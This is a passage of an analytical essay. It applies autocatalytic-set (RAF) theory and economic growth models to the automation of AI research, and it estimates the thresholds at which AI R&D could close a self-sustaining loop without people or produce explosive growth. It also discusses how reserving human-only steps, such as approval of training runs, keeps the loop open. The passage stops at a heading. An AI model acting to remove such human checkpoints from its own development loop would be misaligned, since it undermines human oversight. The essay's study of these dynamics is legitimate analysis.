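*Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (Hordijk and Kauffman, 2022) combined the TAP equation with random catalysis. Each simulated economy started with ten goods and grew to at least 1,000, and every good had the same small probability of catalysing the production of any other. Hordijk and Kauffman ran 1,000 economies at each of 16 values of this probability and searched the finished networks for RAF sets. They found none below a probability of 0.003, a RAF set in about half the runs at 0.0044, and one in almost every run above 0.006.

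At the midpoint of the transition, the average good catalyses 5.5 production processes, compared with one or two reactions per molecule in the polymer model. The model economy needs more catalysis because each good has only one recipe, so a missing catalyst removes that good and everything made from it. The transition is also more complete for the same reason. RAF sets at the midpoint covered at least half of the network and usually nearly all of it, compared with about a tenth in the polymer model. In a single run with a catalysis probability of 0.01, the first RAF set appeared at 405 goods and already included 337 of the production processes.

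This is a real threshold, but only in simulated economies with randomly assigned catalysts. In the simulation, new goods appear at the same rate with or without a catalyst, so the result can't show that a self-sustaining economy innovates faster. And because the probability of catalysis is fixed, each good catalyses more processes as the economy grows, the assumption that Lifson criticised in chemistry. Hordijk and Kauffman's results show that the two models are compatible, which is much weaker than their claim that the results "strongly support" the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set.

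In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2017) analysed patents filed from 1980 to 2011 by about 500,000 firms in more than 3,000 regions of 39 countries. They sorted the patents into 121 technology classes and drew an arrow from one class to another if regions specialising in the first went on to specialise in the second a year later more often than in 1,000 randomised networks. They then searched the resulting network for autocatalytic sets, as Jain and Krishna define them.

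In 1980 there was one small set, almost entirely in chemistry and metallurgy. By 2010 it included about half the classes, and its share of patents had risen from around 10% in the early 1980s to almost 80%. At the start, the average class in the set had twice as many patents as the average class outside it, and by 2011 it had ten times as many.

The study found an autocatalytic structure and a strong correlation with patenting, but no threshold. The set already existed when the data began, and it expanded over decades. The correlation also doesn't establish that membership makes a field more inventive. The set's membership changes from year to year, so average patenting inside it would rise if large classes joined, even if no class patented faster. A common cause, such as the boom in electronics, could also produce both the arrows and the patents. A stronger test would check whether a class's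 patenting accelerates after it joins, compared with similar classes that stay outside.

In *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, Gabora and Steel (2017) apply the theory to ideas in a single mind. Innate knowledge and sensory impressions are the food set, and a memory acts as a catalyst when it helps turn one thought into another. They argue that streams of thought die out if new thoughts arise more slowly than old ones drop out of working memory, and become longer and more frequent if new thoughts arise faster. On their account, the larger brain of *Homo erectus* took our ancestors past this threshold and made cumulative culture possible.

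Gabora and Steel's argument has a threshold, a critical rate that determines whether a thought leads, on average, to enough further thoughts to replace those that fade. In their model, the thoughts that actually occur always form a RAF set, both above and below that rate. They call the model "quite general and schematic" and do not estimate its parameters from data.

They later applied it to archaeology in *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution* (2020). Early toolmakers could have started making simple stone flakes by imitating an accident, such as a falling rock splintering another. The hand axe, which appeared about 1.76 million years ago, required new concepts of edging, thinning and shaping, and a plan that combined them. In the model, these inventions form only a short-lived RAF set. Gabora and Steel suggest that about a million years of cultural stasis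 followed the hand axe because thoughts still triggered one another too rarely to sustain the process. But they have no independent measurement of that rate, and infer that it was low from the same stasis it is supposed to explain.

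## Treating AI research tasks as a catalytic network

The definition of a RAF set isn't specific to chemistry, so it can also describe AI research. A reaction becomes a research task, which turns inputs into a product such as code, training data, experimental results or a trained model. The catalyst is the person or model that does the task, because writing a program doesn't use up the programmer or model that writes it. The food set contains chips, electricity, published research, text and, at first, people. The mapping is only an illustration, and the numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

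The closest published precedent appears to concern software components rather than research tasks. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) designed a control system that starts from a small "seed" of human-written code and adds and deletes its own components as it runs. They describe such systems as autocatalytic sets because the components create one another. Their prototype learned to hold a conversation with people by observing others do it. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) treats all existing knowledge as a catalyst for new knowledge, whose growth is slowed by scarce resources and lost information. However, an equation for total knowledge can't identify a missing task, and a single missing task can prevent closure. The innovation network of Davidson and colleagues comes closer, but its links carry productivity gains between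 sectors of the economy.

Gabora and Steel warn that results about chemical networks do not apply directly to human thought, although related mathematical techniques do. The same caution holds for research. We can't infer anything about an AI company from the fact that a polymer network needs about 1.5 catalysed reactions per molecule, but the deletion algorithm works on any list of tasks.

### Removing people from the food set

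Consider a pipeline of six tasks. "AI" in the last column means the finished model that task 6 produces.

| Task | Inputs | Product | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a direction | Published research | Plan | People |
| 2. Write the code | Plan | Code | People or AI |
| 3. Prepare the data | Published text | Training data | People or AI |
| 4. Run experiments | Code, chips | Results | People or AI |
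| 5. Train a model | Code, data, results, chips | New model | People or AI |
| 6. Test and correct it | New model | Finished model | People or AI |

With people in the food set, all six tasks form a RAF set. This was already true when people did all the tasks, so the loop is not new. The important question is whether a RAF set remains when people are removed from the food set.

AI can do five of the six tasks in this pipeline, so φ is 83% counted in tasks, but the pipeline has no self-sustaining set. The first round of the algorithm deletes task 1, which only people can do. Nothing then produces a plan, so there is no code, no results and no model. The second round deletes tasks 2, 4, 5 and 6 because they lack inputs, and task 3 because it has lost its catalyst, although it has all its inputs.

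This is slightly too strict, because the algorithm requires everything to be built from the food set, while in reality the company still has last year's finished model on its servers. If we add that model to the food set, task 3 survives on its own, and AI keeps preparing data that nobody trains on. Closure therefore requires a surviving set that includes the tasks that produce a successor.

The existing model also allows the loop to start. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, notes that some RAF sets can start only after a reaction has happened uncatalysed. Research tasks don't happen spontaneously, so people had to build the first models. *Self-sustaining autocatalytic networks within open-ended reaction systems* (2015) defines a "pseudo-RAF" as a set that could persist once it exists but can never form from the food set alone. An AI system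 that improves its own current version, instead of training a successor from scratch, would be like a pseudo-RAF because the model is one of its own inputs. This hardly affects closure as long as somebody keeps a copy of the model.

*Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood* (2024) describes a similar handover inside a single mind or machine. An outside stimulus initially catalyses the first reaction. Once a later product of the network can catalyse that reaction too, the network no longer needs the stimulus. The paper concludes that "current AIs are not autocatalytic". In the six-task pipeline, people are the stimulus, and the handover is complete for every task except task 1.

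The human-only task could realistically be choosing a research direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which AI agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

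A pipeline can also bypass a human-only task. Suppose AI can produce a usable plan by trying many small changes and keeping those that work. If this is added as a seventh task, removing people deletes only task 1, and the other six tasks form a RAF set. Anthropic argues that most AI progress already happens this way, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, human judgement about research directions is valuable but not essential.

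The theory offers a way to tell the two apart. Hordijk and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm can determine whether every self-sustaining subset of a RAF set contains a given reaction. The method is to delete the reaction and run the algorithm on the rest. If no self-sustaining subset remains, the reaction is essential. A company with an accurate list of its research tasks and who can do each could run the same check on every task that still needs a person.

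### The closure threshold

How large φ must be for closure depends mainly on how many tasks have a substitute. Suppose that making a successor takes 20 essential steps and that each step has m alternative methods. AI can do each method with probability φ, independently of the others, so φ is the expected automated share counted in methods. AI fails at a step only if it can do none of the m methods, which has probability (1 − φ)^m. The chance that it manages all 20 steps is

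(1 − (1 − φ)^m)^20

The table shows the automated share at which this chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Methods per step | 10% chance of closure | Even chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 93% |
| 5 | 36% | 49% | 65% |
| 10 | 20% | 29% | 41% |

The critical density of automation therefore depends on how many methods each step has. If each step has only one, AI must be able to do nearly everything, but if each has ten, AI needs to be capable of less than a third of the methods for an even chance. Hordijk and Kauffman's simulated economies likewise needed more catalysis than the polymer model because each good had only one recipe.

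The number of steps matters much less. With five methods per step, going from 20 steps to 200 raises the even-chance share from 49% to 68%.

But the average number of methods can be misleading. If 19 of the steps have ten methods each and the last has only one, an even chance of closure requires a share of 51% instead of 29%. A 90% chance requires 90% instead of 41%, because closure can never be more likely than success at that last step. The six-task pipeline has the same problem. A company's few least replaceable tasks are therefore a better guide to how close it is to closure than its overall automated share.

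### The amplification threshold

A closed loop does not necessarily accelerate. The deletion algorithm cannot determine whether it will, because it treats a mediocre successor and a better one as the same catalyst. Acceleration depends on how much each improvement contributes to further improvements.

Suppose that an improvement in one task speeds up c other tasks, each by a weight w. The weight is relative to rising difficulty, so w = 0.4 means that the help a task receives makes up for 40% of the extra difficulty that an equal improvement of its own would bring. Only the automated share φ of tasks can receive the help and pass it on. Each improvement then leads to about φc further ones of relative size w, and the network's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance per round, is roughly φcw. Gains amplify when this exceeds 1, so the critical share is

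φ = 1/(cw)

With c = 5 and w = 0.4, the critical share is 50% of tasks. At 40% the eigenvalue is 0.8, and an improvement fades to about a tenth of its size after ten rounds. At 60% the eigenvalue is 1.2, and the improvement grows about sixfold over the same ten rounds. If w is only 0.15, the eigenvalue is 0.75 even at full automation, so the loop closes but doesn't amplify improvements.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold of the same form from a model of AI development. The reproduction number is

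R = χa/σ

where a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, σ is how fast progress gets harder, and χ is the fraction of the potential gain that survives the development process and reaches the next system. In the simple network, φ plays the part of χ and cw the part of a/σ. If AI does all the research on fixed computing power and no gain gets lost on the way, a equals λ and σ equals β in the idea production function. R is then the return to research r, so the condition that r exceed 1 is the special case of a network with a single loop.

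Cunningham and colleagues show where a weight such as w could come from. They draw AI research as a graph and give each arrow an elasticity. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, so halving any one of them halves the loop's strength. The strengths of parallel loops add up. Suppose that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The loop has a strength of 0.4, which is enough for acceleration if the difficulty exponent β is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

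The formula φcw also assumes that automated tasks are scattered at random through the network. Under that assumption, the eigenvalue is 0.8 when AI can do 40% of tasks. It rises to 1.6 if four of the five tasks that each automated task helps are also automated, and falls to 0.4 if only one is. Two companies with the same automated share can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold. Many of the tasks AI has taken over so far involve code, so they probably do help one another, which would lower the critical share.

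Burtsev finds the same effect between organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also picks up gains of 0.4 from the other. Neither would amplify alone, but together they would, because the pair has an eigenvalue of 1.1. Measurements inside one laboratory could miss this.

The simple network also adds up the gains from different tasks, so in this model fast tasks can make up for slow ones. When every task is necessary, the slow tasks done by humans limit overall progress. Growth models with complementary tasks cover this case.

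### How far the analogy holds

The biggest difference from the chemical models is that one AI model can do most of the tasks. Kim and Sönmez's networks with very unequal catalysts come close, since a single molecule in them can catalyse an entire RAF set. The closure formula can still hold when methods share a catalyst. If difficulty varied at random across methods and AI could do every method below some level of difficulty, each method would still succeed independently of the others. Whether the formula holds depends on which methods succeed or fail together. The next table gives the automated share needed for an even chance of closure with 20 steps.

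| What succeeds or fails together | 1 method per step | 5 methods | 10 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent) | 97% | 49% | 29% |
| All methods for the same step | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| The same method across all steps | 50% | 13% | 7% |
| Everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If AI lacks the judgement to choose a direction, it may fail at every way of choosing one, and having alternatives then doesn't help. If it masters a general method such as large-scale trial and error, it may be able to use that method at every step, and closure then comes very early. Correlation between successes can therefore raise or lower the threshold. When everything succeeds or fails together, the chance of closure equals φ, and there is no sharp threshold.

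Current evidence fits the pessimistic case better, because AI's failures cluster by type of task. *AI for Auto-Research* (Cottereau, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research process from first idea to publication, found AI strong on structured tasks and on work with tools or retrieved sources, but unreliable on novel ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement. Anthropic likewise finds that its model Claude is much worse than people at choosing goals in both engineering and research. Alternatives would help most at these steps, which seem to fail together.

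Another problem is that catalysis is a matter of degree, while the RAF test gives only a yes or a no. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) grades 1,250 papers by how closed their loops are, starting from systems that keep a human in the loop. Even for a single task, such as choosing a research direction, whether AI counts as able to do it can depend on how good the human choice it is compared with was. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for the next step. The best model, in April 2026, did better than the researcher 64% of the time, as judged by another AI model. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

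*Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (Steel and Hordijk, 2018) adds reaction rates to the theory and shows that a fast algorithm can find an optimal RAF set. For research, a rate would have to cover quality and cost as well as speed. Setting a minimum standard for any of these raises the closure threshold, because it excludes some tasks that AI can do only badly or expensively.

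Scarce computing power has a similar effect. In Tadepalli's model, a fixed stock of chips has to serve all automated tasks. If the chips do the work of X researchers and the company employs L people, automating more than X/(L + X) of the tasks adds nothing, because people have to go back to tasks that AI can already do. With X = 300 and L = 100, the limit is 75% until AI becomes more efficient.

Partial catalysis lowers the critical share for amplification. A person who works with AI benefits when the AI improves, even though the task does not count towards φ. If tasks that still need a person receive a quarter of the full gain, the critical share in the example falls from 50% to 33%. If they receive half, gains reach the threshold with no fully automated tasks. Burtsev makes a related point about χ. It can be high with people in the loop if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently,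 and low in a highly autonomous system whose output fails its tests. Estimating the strength of the loop from the automated share can therefore give a result that is much too high or much too low.

Companies also redesign tasks around AI, which lowers the closure threshold by adding methods. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they go in. In a retrospective test, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's main website, so it is the beginning of a second method but not yet a full substitute for human review. Going from one method to two at every step would lower the even-chance share from 97% to 82%. A survey limited to whether AI can do the old tasks in the old way would not count these added methods.

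New tasks make closure less likely. Adding five steps barely matters if each step has five methods, because the share needed for an even chance of closure rises only from 49% to 51%. But a single new step that only people can do rules out closure. Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic because AI was writing so much more code, and the company expects people to move towards oversight and verification as AI takes over more of the development work.

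People deliberately reserve some steps for humans, so whether the loop closes depends partly on their decisions. Nivel and colleagues barred their system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, so that it would stay within its designers' constraints. Similarly, a company that requires a person to approve every training run keeps its loop open for as long as it enforces the rule, however capable its models become.

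Other new tasks are optional, and they distort the automated share without moving either threshold. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. Suppose AI does 50 of a company's 100 research tasks and then takes on 100 more of this kind. φ, counted in tasks, rises from 50% to 75%, but people still do the same 50 tasks.

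## Growth models that give an automation threshold

The amplification threshold of 1/(cw) depends on weights that had to be invented for the examples above. Growth economists have derived similar thresholds from quantities they can estimate, such as how fast ideas get harder to find and what share of income goes to workers. Their models cover the whole economy, so investment and the supply of chips can grow along with AI, whereas the earlier definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds computing power fixed. Economists call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising instead of leveling off.

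### A loop between machines and ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research like production, as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. Let φ_Y be the share of production tasks that machines do, and φ_A the share of research tasks. Output Y and technology A then follow two equations:

Y = A^σ K^(φ_Y) L^(1−φ_Y)

dA/dt = δ K^(φ_A) A^(1−β)

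K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and σ is the elasticity of output with respect to technology. The number of researchers is fixed, so it is part of the constant δ. As before, β is the difficulty exponent.

Both equations combine tasks in what economists call Cobb–Douglas form. If machines do 20% of research tasks, 1% more machines raises research input by 0.2%, no matter how far the human tasks lag behind the automated ones. A thousandfold increase in machines would raise research input about fourfold.

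Better technology raises output, and the economy invests part of that output in more machines. Because each additional machine adds less than the one before, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by σ/(1−φ_Y) per cent. More machines in turn speed up research until rising difficulty cancels the gain, which happens once technology has improved by φ_A/β per cent for each 1% of additional machines. Multiplying the two effects gives the strength of the whole loop:

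loop gain = σφ_A / ((1−φ_Y)β)

If the loop gain is above 1, growth is explosive and ends in a finite-time singularity. Suppose machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and β is 0.5. The loop gain is then 2σ, so growth explodes if σ is above 0.5, even though people still do half the tasks.

The condition is correct, but Aghion and colleagues' 2019 proof contained an error. The economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a shorter proof that the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote, along with the interpretation of the formula as a loop gain.

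Aghion and colleagues give another example of acceleration without a singularity. If machines do all the work in production while technology A improves at a steady rate g, output grows at the rate g + sA, where s is the share of output invested. This rate rises forever but is finite at every date.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) applies the same condition to an economy that automates its tasks in order of complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity level, which rises steadily as computing improves. With σ = 1, growth becomes explosive once φ_A/((1−φ_Y)β) exceeds 1.

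A common estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.1. At that value, the threshold is 76% if machines do the same share of tasks in production and research. Very high automation in production can make up for little automation in research, because the term 1−φ_Y approaches zero. If machines do only 5% of research tasks, the threshold is about 98% of production tasks.

Korinek and Suh assume that the economy saves a constant share of its income and that machines never wear out. Their threshold leaves out resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, which they expect will eventually hold back both production and research.

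### Software and chips

A single β for all technology hides large differences between fields. In the innovation-network model of Davidson and colleagues, each technology has its own difficulty exponent, and progress in one can speed up research in another. For example, better chips help researchers develop better AI, which in turn helps them design chips. Google DeepMind has reportedly used its AI system AlphaChip to help design every generation of Google's AI chips since 2020.

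Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a January draft of the same paper, begin with just these two technologies. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of chips, and let the research staff be constant. Then

software growth rate = H^u / S^(β_S)

chip growth rate = S^v / H^(β_H)

The exponents u and v measure spillovers between chips and software. A 1% improvement in chips raises the growth rate of software by u%, and a 1% improvement in software raises the growth rate of chips by v%.

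Suppose that chips become twice as good. Software research speeds up, and the extra speed lasts until software has doubled u/β_S times, when rising difficulty has used it up. In the same way, each doubling of software supports v/β_H doublings of chips. The original doubling of chips therefore leads, by way of software, to this many further doublings of chips:

uv / (β_S β_H)

The two technologies explode together if this number is above 1, which happens when the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the difficulty exponents.

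For example, suppose β_S is 1 and β_H is 0.5, so the product of the difficulty exponents is 0.5. If both spillovers are 0.6, their product is 0.36. Each doubling of chips then produces only 0.72 of a further doubling, and growth fades. If both spillovers are 0.8, their product is 0.64, each doubling produces 1.28 more, and growth explodes. In both cases, software research and chip research each have steeply diminishing returns on their own, so someone studying either field in isolation would rule out an explosion.

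The rule for any number of technologies uses the dominant eigenvalue. The exponents go into a square table, or matrix, whose entries show how much the speed of progress in each technology (dS/dt rather than the growth rate) rises when another technology, or the same one, improves by 1%. For software and chips the matrix is

| Speed of progress in | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
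| Software | 1 − β_S | u |
| Chips | v | 1 − β_H |

When all technologies improve by 1%, growth rates stay the same if the speed of progress also rises by 1%, and increase if it rises by more. The dominant eigenvalue measures how much speed rises in response for the mix of technologies that the network tends towards, so growth is explosive when the eigenvalue is above 1. In the example, it is 0.90 with spillovers of 0.6 and 1.09 with spillovers of 0.8.

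### Why replacing labour with machines adds a loop

Money can also link sectors. Higher output pays for more machines, but in modern economies it does not increase the population. When a machine takes over a task from a worker, the input to that task starts to grow with the economy, which creates a feedback loop.

For most of history, human labour was part of such a loop. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes how rising output increased the population as well as capital and technology over the last 10,000 years, so growth accelerated. In the late 19th century, the shift to smaller families broke the link between output and population. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly steady rate. If AI does the work of people, labour can again grow with output.

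The existing loop is very weak. In their January draft, Davidson and colleagues use economy-wide figures in which capital's share is 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research, and β is 3.4. With σ = 1, the loop gain is 0.1/(0.6 × 3.4), or about 0.05, so a 1% improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of only about 0.05% through the loop. Automation strengthens the loop by raising the share of machines in production and research.

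For AI, this economic loop runs through revenue and investment. According to the January draft, the full cost of building a leading AI model has grown about tenfold every two years for six years. If that continued, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1% of US GDP. Davidson and colleagues think this growth is unlikely to continue unless AI itself raises output, because the spending has to be funded. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes the threshold as the point at which each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

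### The explosion condition

The full model has four sectors: production of goods and services, software research, chip research, and general research, which improves technology in the rest of the economy. Growth is explosive if

φ_Y + φ_S/β_S + φ_H/β_H + φ_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The terms are defined as follows:

- φ_Y, φ_S, φ_H and φ_A are the automated shares in production, software research, chip research and general research. They count only tasks that workers used to do. Because every task has an equal share of spending in this model, counting by cost gives the same result.
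- β_S, β_H and β_A are the difficulty exponents of the three kinds of research.
- α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is the labour share. (In the January draft, α stands for the labour share itself. Neither is the α that Davidson and Houlden use for the weight of labour in research.)

A short calculation shows where the condition comes from. The amount of work that AI can do depends on the quality of its software, the quality of its chips and the amount the economy spends on chips, which rises with output. Suppose that this supply of AI labour increases by 1%:

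- Software research gets φ_S per cent more input, which supports φ_S/β_S per cent better software.
- Chip research gets φ_H per cent more input, which supports φ_H/β_H per cent better chips.
- Output rises by φ_Y per cent because AI does more of the work in production. This includes the effect of the additional ordinary machines that the higher output pays for.
- General technology improves by φ_A/β_A per cent. Since this too pays for more ordinary machines, output rises by that amount divided by 1−α.

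Better software, better chips and higher output all increase the supply of AI labour, so the four effects add together. If the total is above 1%, the original 1% increase leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates.

The formula assumes that researchers working in parallel do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), so 1/β is the return to research r. The table uses β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of two thirds. The difficulty exponents come from historical studies of research productivity. The third column shows how much each sector would add to the sum if AI did all of that sector's tasks.

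| Sector | Difficulty exponent | Contribution when fully automated | Threshold if only this sector is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5.00 | 20% |
| Software research | 1 | 1.00 | Exactly at the threshold at 100% |
| Goods and services | none | 1.00 | Exactly at the threshold at 100% |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.48 | Out of reach |
| All four equally | | 7.48 | 13% |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 1/7.48, or about 13%. The paper's April 2026 draft and the later column both give this figure. It also follows from the values in the January draft, which calls the threshold "strikingly low".

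Most of the reduction comes from treating AI's own technologies separately. Without the software and chip terms, the condition is the same as Korinek and Suh's. (Ordinary machines already do a share α of production, and AI takes over a share φ_Y of the remainder, which leaves people with (1−α)(1−φ_Y).) The threshold for equal automation would then be 67% of the tasks that workers do now.

This also explains an apparent disagreement with Trammell and Korinek, who conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. The table is consistent with this for general research, where even full automation contributes less than half of what is needed. Chip research can contribute much more because its difficulty exponent is so low.

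### What the 13% depends on

The 13% threshold for equal automation, the paper's most quoted number, depends mostly on chip research, which contributes two thirds of the sum. The chip exponent β_H is 0.2, which means that each doubling of cumulative research input makes chips better by a factor of 32. If β_H were 1, the same as for software, chip research would contribute 1 to the sum instead of 5, and the threshold would rise to 29%. Doubling the software exponent β_S to 2 would raise the threshold only to 14%.

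(The column puts the effect of automating a task in chip research at about ten times that of automating one in the production of final goods. With the values above, the ratio is five for goods production and ten for general research.)

Automation is furthest along in software research, but this sector only just reaches the threshold by itself. With chips and investment fixed, growth accelerates only if the automated share of tasks, φ_S, exceeds β_S. At β_S = 1, even complete automation gives only steady exponential growth. At 0.8 the threshold would be 80% of tasks, and at 1.2 software research could never explode on its own. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment showed that the software loop is weaker still if experiments need scarce computing power as well as labour.

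However, when the other loops also operate, software research needs only a small contribution from them. The next table shows how much of every other sector AI would have to automate, given how much of software research it has already automated.

| Software research automated | Needed in every other sector if β_H = 0.2 | Needed in every other sector if β_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 40% |
| 25% | 12% | 30% |
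| 50% | 8% | 20% |
| 75% | 4% | 10% |
| 100% | Just above 0% | Just above 0% |

The last row holds only for β_S = 1. If β_S were 1.25, full automation of software research would contribute 0.8, and the other sectors would have to supply the remaining 0.2. With β_H = 0.2, that would take about 3% automation in each of them.

So the exact value of β_S is decisive for a software-only explosion but matters much less for the economy as a whole. The 13% threshold is not comparable to the 26% of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision at Anthropic in August 2026, because one company's software research is a small part of what the 13% covers. Even if all software research in the world were automated to the same degree, it would contribute only 0.26 to a sum that has to exceed 1.

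The low thresholds also depend on the Cobb–Douglas rule, under which rapid progress in a few tasks can keep raising total output indefinitely. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated, which gives some reason to doubt the rule. If computers had done 13% of the economy's tasks throughout that time, and the output of those tasks had grown as fast as computing speed, then under the rule this alone would have multiplied total output by 27. Computers did a smaller share of tasks for most of the period, so the calculation is only a rough check, but it suggests that slow tasks limit total output more than the rule implies. Davidson and colleagues add such bottlenecks in an extension and find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

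### Links with strengths

The innovation network and Jain and Krishna's catalytic network both have a threshold at a dominant eigenvalue of 1, but they reach it differently. In the catalytic network, the eigenvalue jumps when the first cycle closes. The innovation network has cycles from the beginning, since people have long used computers to design better computers. Its links vary in strength, and rising difficulty dampens every round of feedback. Automation gradually strengthens the existing links until together they outweigh the difficulty.

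A task that only people can do matters much less in the growth model than in the RAF test. In the six-task pipeline, one such task was enough to prevent closure. In the growth model, people remain to do that task, so it reduces the strength of the software loop by only a sixth. With β_S = 0.8, the loop's strength is 0.83/0.8, or 1.04, which is enough for growth to accelerate without closure. With β_S = 1, the strength is 0.83 and growth fades.

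The growth model is more realistic if a few researchers can handle the remaining task, choosing directions, for a vastly larger amount of AI work. But if people can only choose directions at the old pace, a thousandfold increase in code and experiments from AI may be worth far less than the Cobb–Douglas rule implies.

### From a threshold to a date

The explosion condition determines how growth behaves in the long run, but not when an explosion would occur. Calculating the date also requires knowing how fast the technologies are improving at the start and how far the sum is above 1.

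Aghion and colleagues solve a simple equation in which each 1% improvement in technology raises the growth rate by ε per cent. For any ε above zero, a singularity arrives after 1/(εg) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If technology initially grows at 3% a year, the singularity is 333 years away when ε is 0.1 and 67 years away when ε is 0.5. If it initially grows at 100% a year, the waits are 10 years and 2 years.

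AI starts from a high growth rate. According to estimates that Davidson and colleagues cite in the column, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. General technology and output grow far more slowly, so the timing also depends on which feedback loops contribute most to growth.

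Davidson and colleagues simulated the full model in several scenarios. In the April draft, a rise in automation of 15 percentage points leads to a singularity after 16 years, and a rise of 20 points leads to one within nine years. In the abstract of the later NBER version, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The middle column of the table gives the sum in the explosion condition, calculated with the values above. This assumes that the rises in the April draft start from zero and apply equally to all sectors.

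| Automation | Sum in the explosion condition | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 15 points | 1.12 | 16 years |
| Rise of 20 points | 1.50 | Within 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.32 | Within 6 years |

The third scenario has a smaller sum than the second but reaches the singularity sooner, so the size of the sum does not determine the order in which the scenarios reach it. The most likely reason the third is faster is that it concentrates automation in software, the technology that can improve fastest, although the drafts may also differ in their starting values.

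None of these dates is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year result as an illustrative calculation that leaves out bottlenecks. They add that output may take many decades to diverge if the loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold requires. In the scenario, automation happens at the start, while real companies would need time to adopt it.

Growth also speeds up well before the threshold. If the sum is 0.5, a 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, totalling 2%. At 0.9 the total is 10%, and it rises without limit as the sum approaches 1. Davidson and colleagues accordingly find that automating about 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that growth becomes explosive at 13%. Economies with 12% and 14% of their tasks automated might look much the same for decades, although in this model only the second would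 eventually reach explosive growth.

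## Why the automated share alone does not settle it

The Cobb–Douglas rule behind the 13% threshold lets fast tasks make up for slow ones without limit, but much research doesn't work that way. Suppose each result in a laboratory takes a day of coding and a day of deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding a thousand times faster, a result takes just over one day instead of two, so output is 1.998 times what it was. No further speedup in coding alone could more than double the original output.

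### Tasks that need one another

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, people use σ per cent more of it relative to them. (The σ in Aghion and colleagues' loop gain is a different quantity.) In the laboratory example σ is 0, because every result needs the two tasks in fixed proportions. Under the Cobb–Douglas rule σ is 1. When σ is between 0 and 1, more of one task partly makes up for a shortage of the other. For instance, a laboratory with plenty of code can test more bad ideas. But as long as σ is below 1, every task is necessary, and output stays finite even with an unlimited amount of some tasks.

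Suppose AI takes over a share φ of the working hours and supplies unlimited labour for them, while a fixed staff moves to the tasks that remain. Output can then rise at most by a factor of

(1/(1−φ))^(1/(1−σ))

The table applies this to φ = 50%. The middle column shows what happens if AI supplies only a thousand times as much labour as the staff.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the staff's labour | Output with unlimited AI labour |
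|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.61 | 5.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.83 | 20 times | 59 times |
| 1 | 63 times | No limit |

Models of AI and growth mostly use values between 0.3 and 0.7. In that range, automating half the work brings a large one-time gain and then almost nothing more, however good the AI gets at its half.

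### The case for weak links

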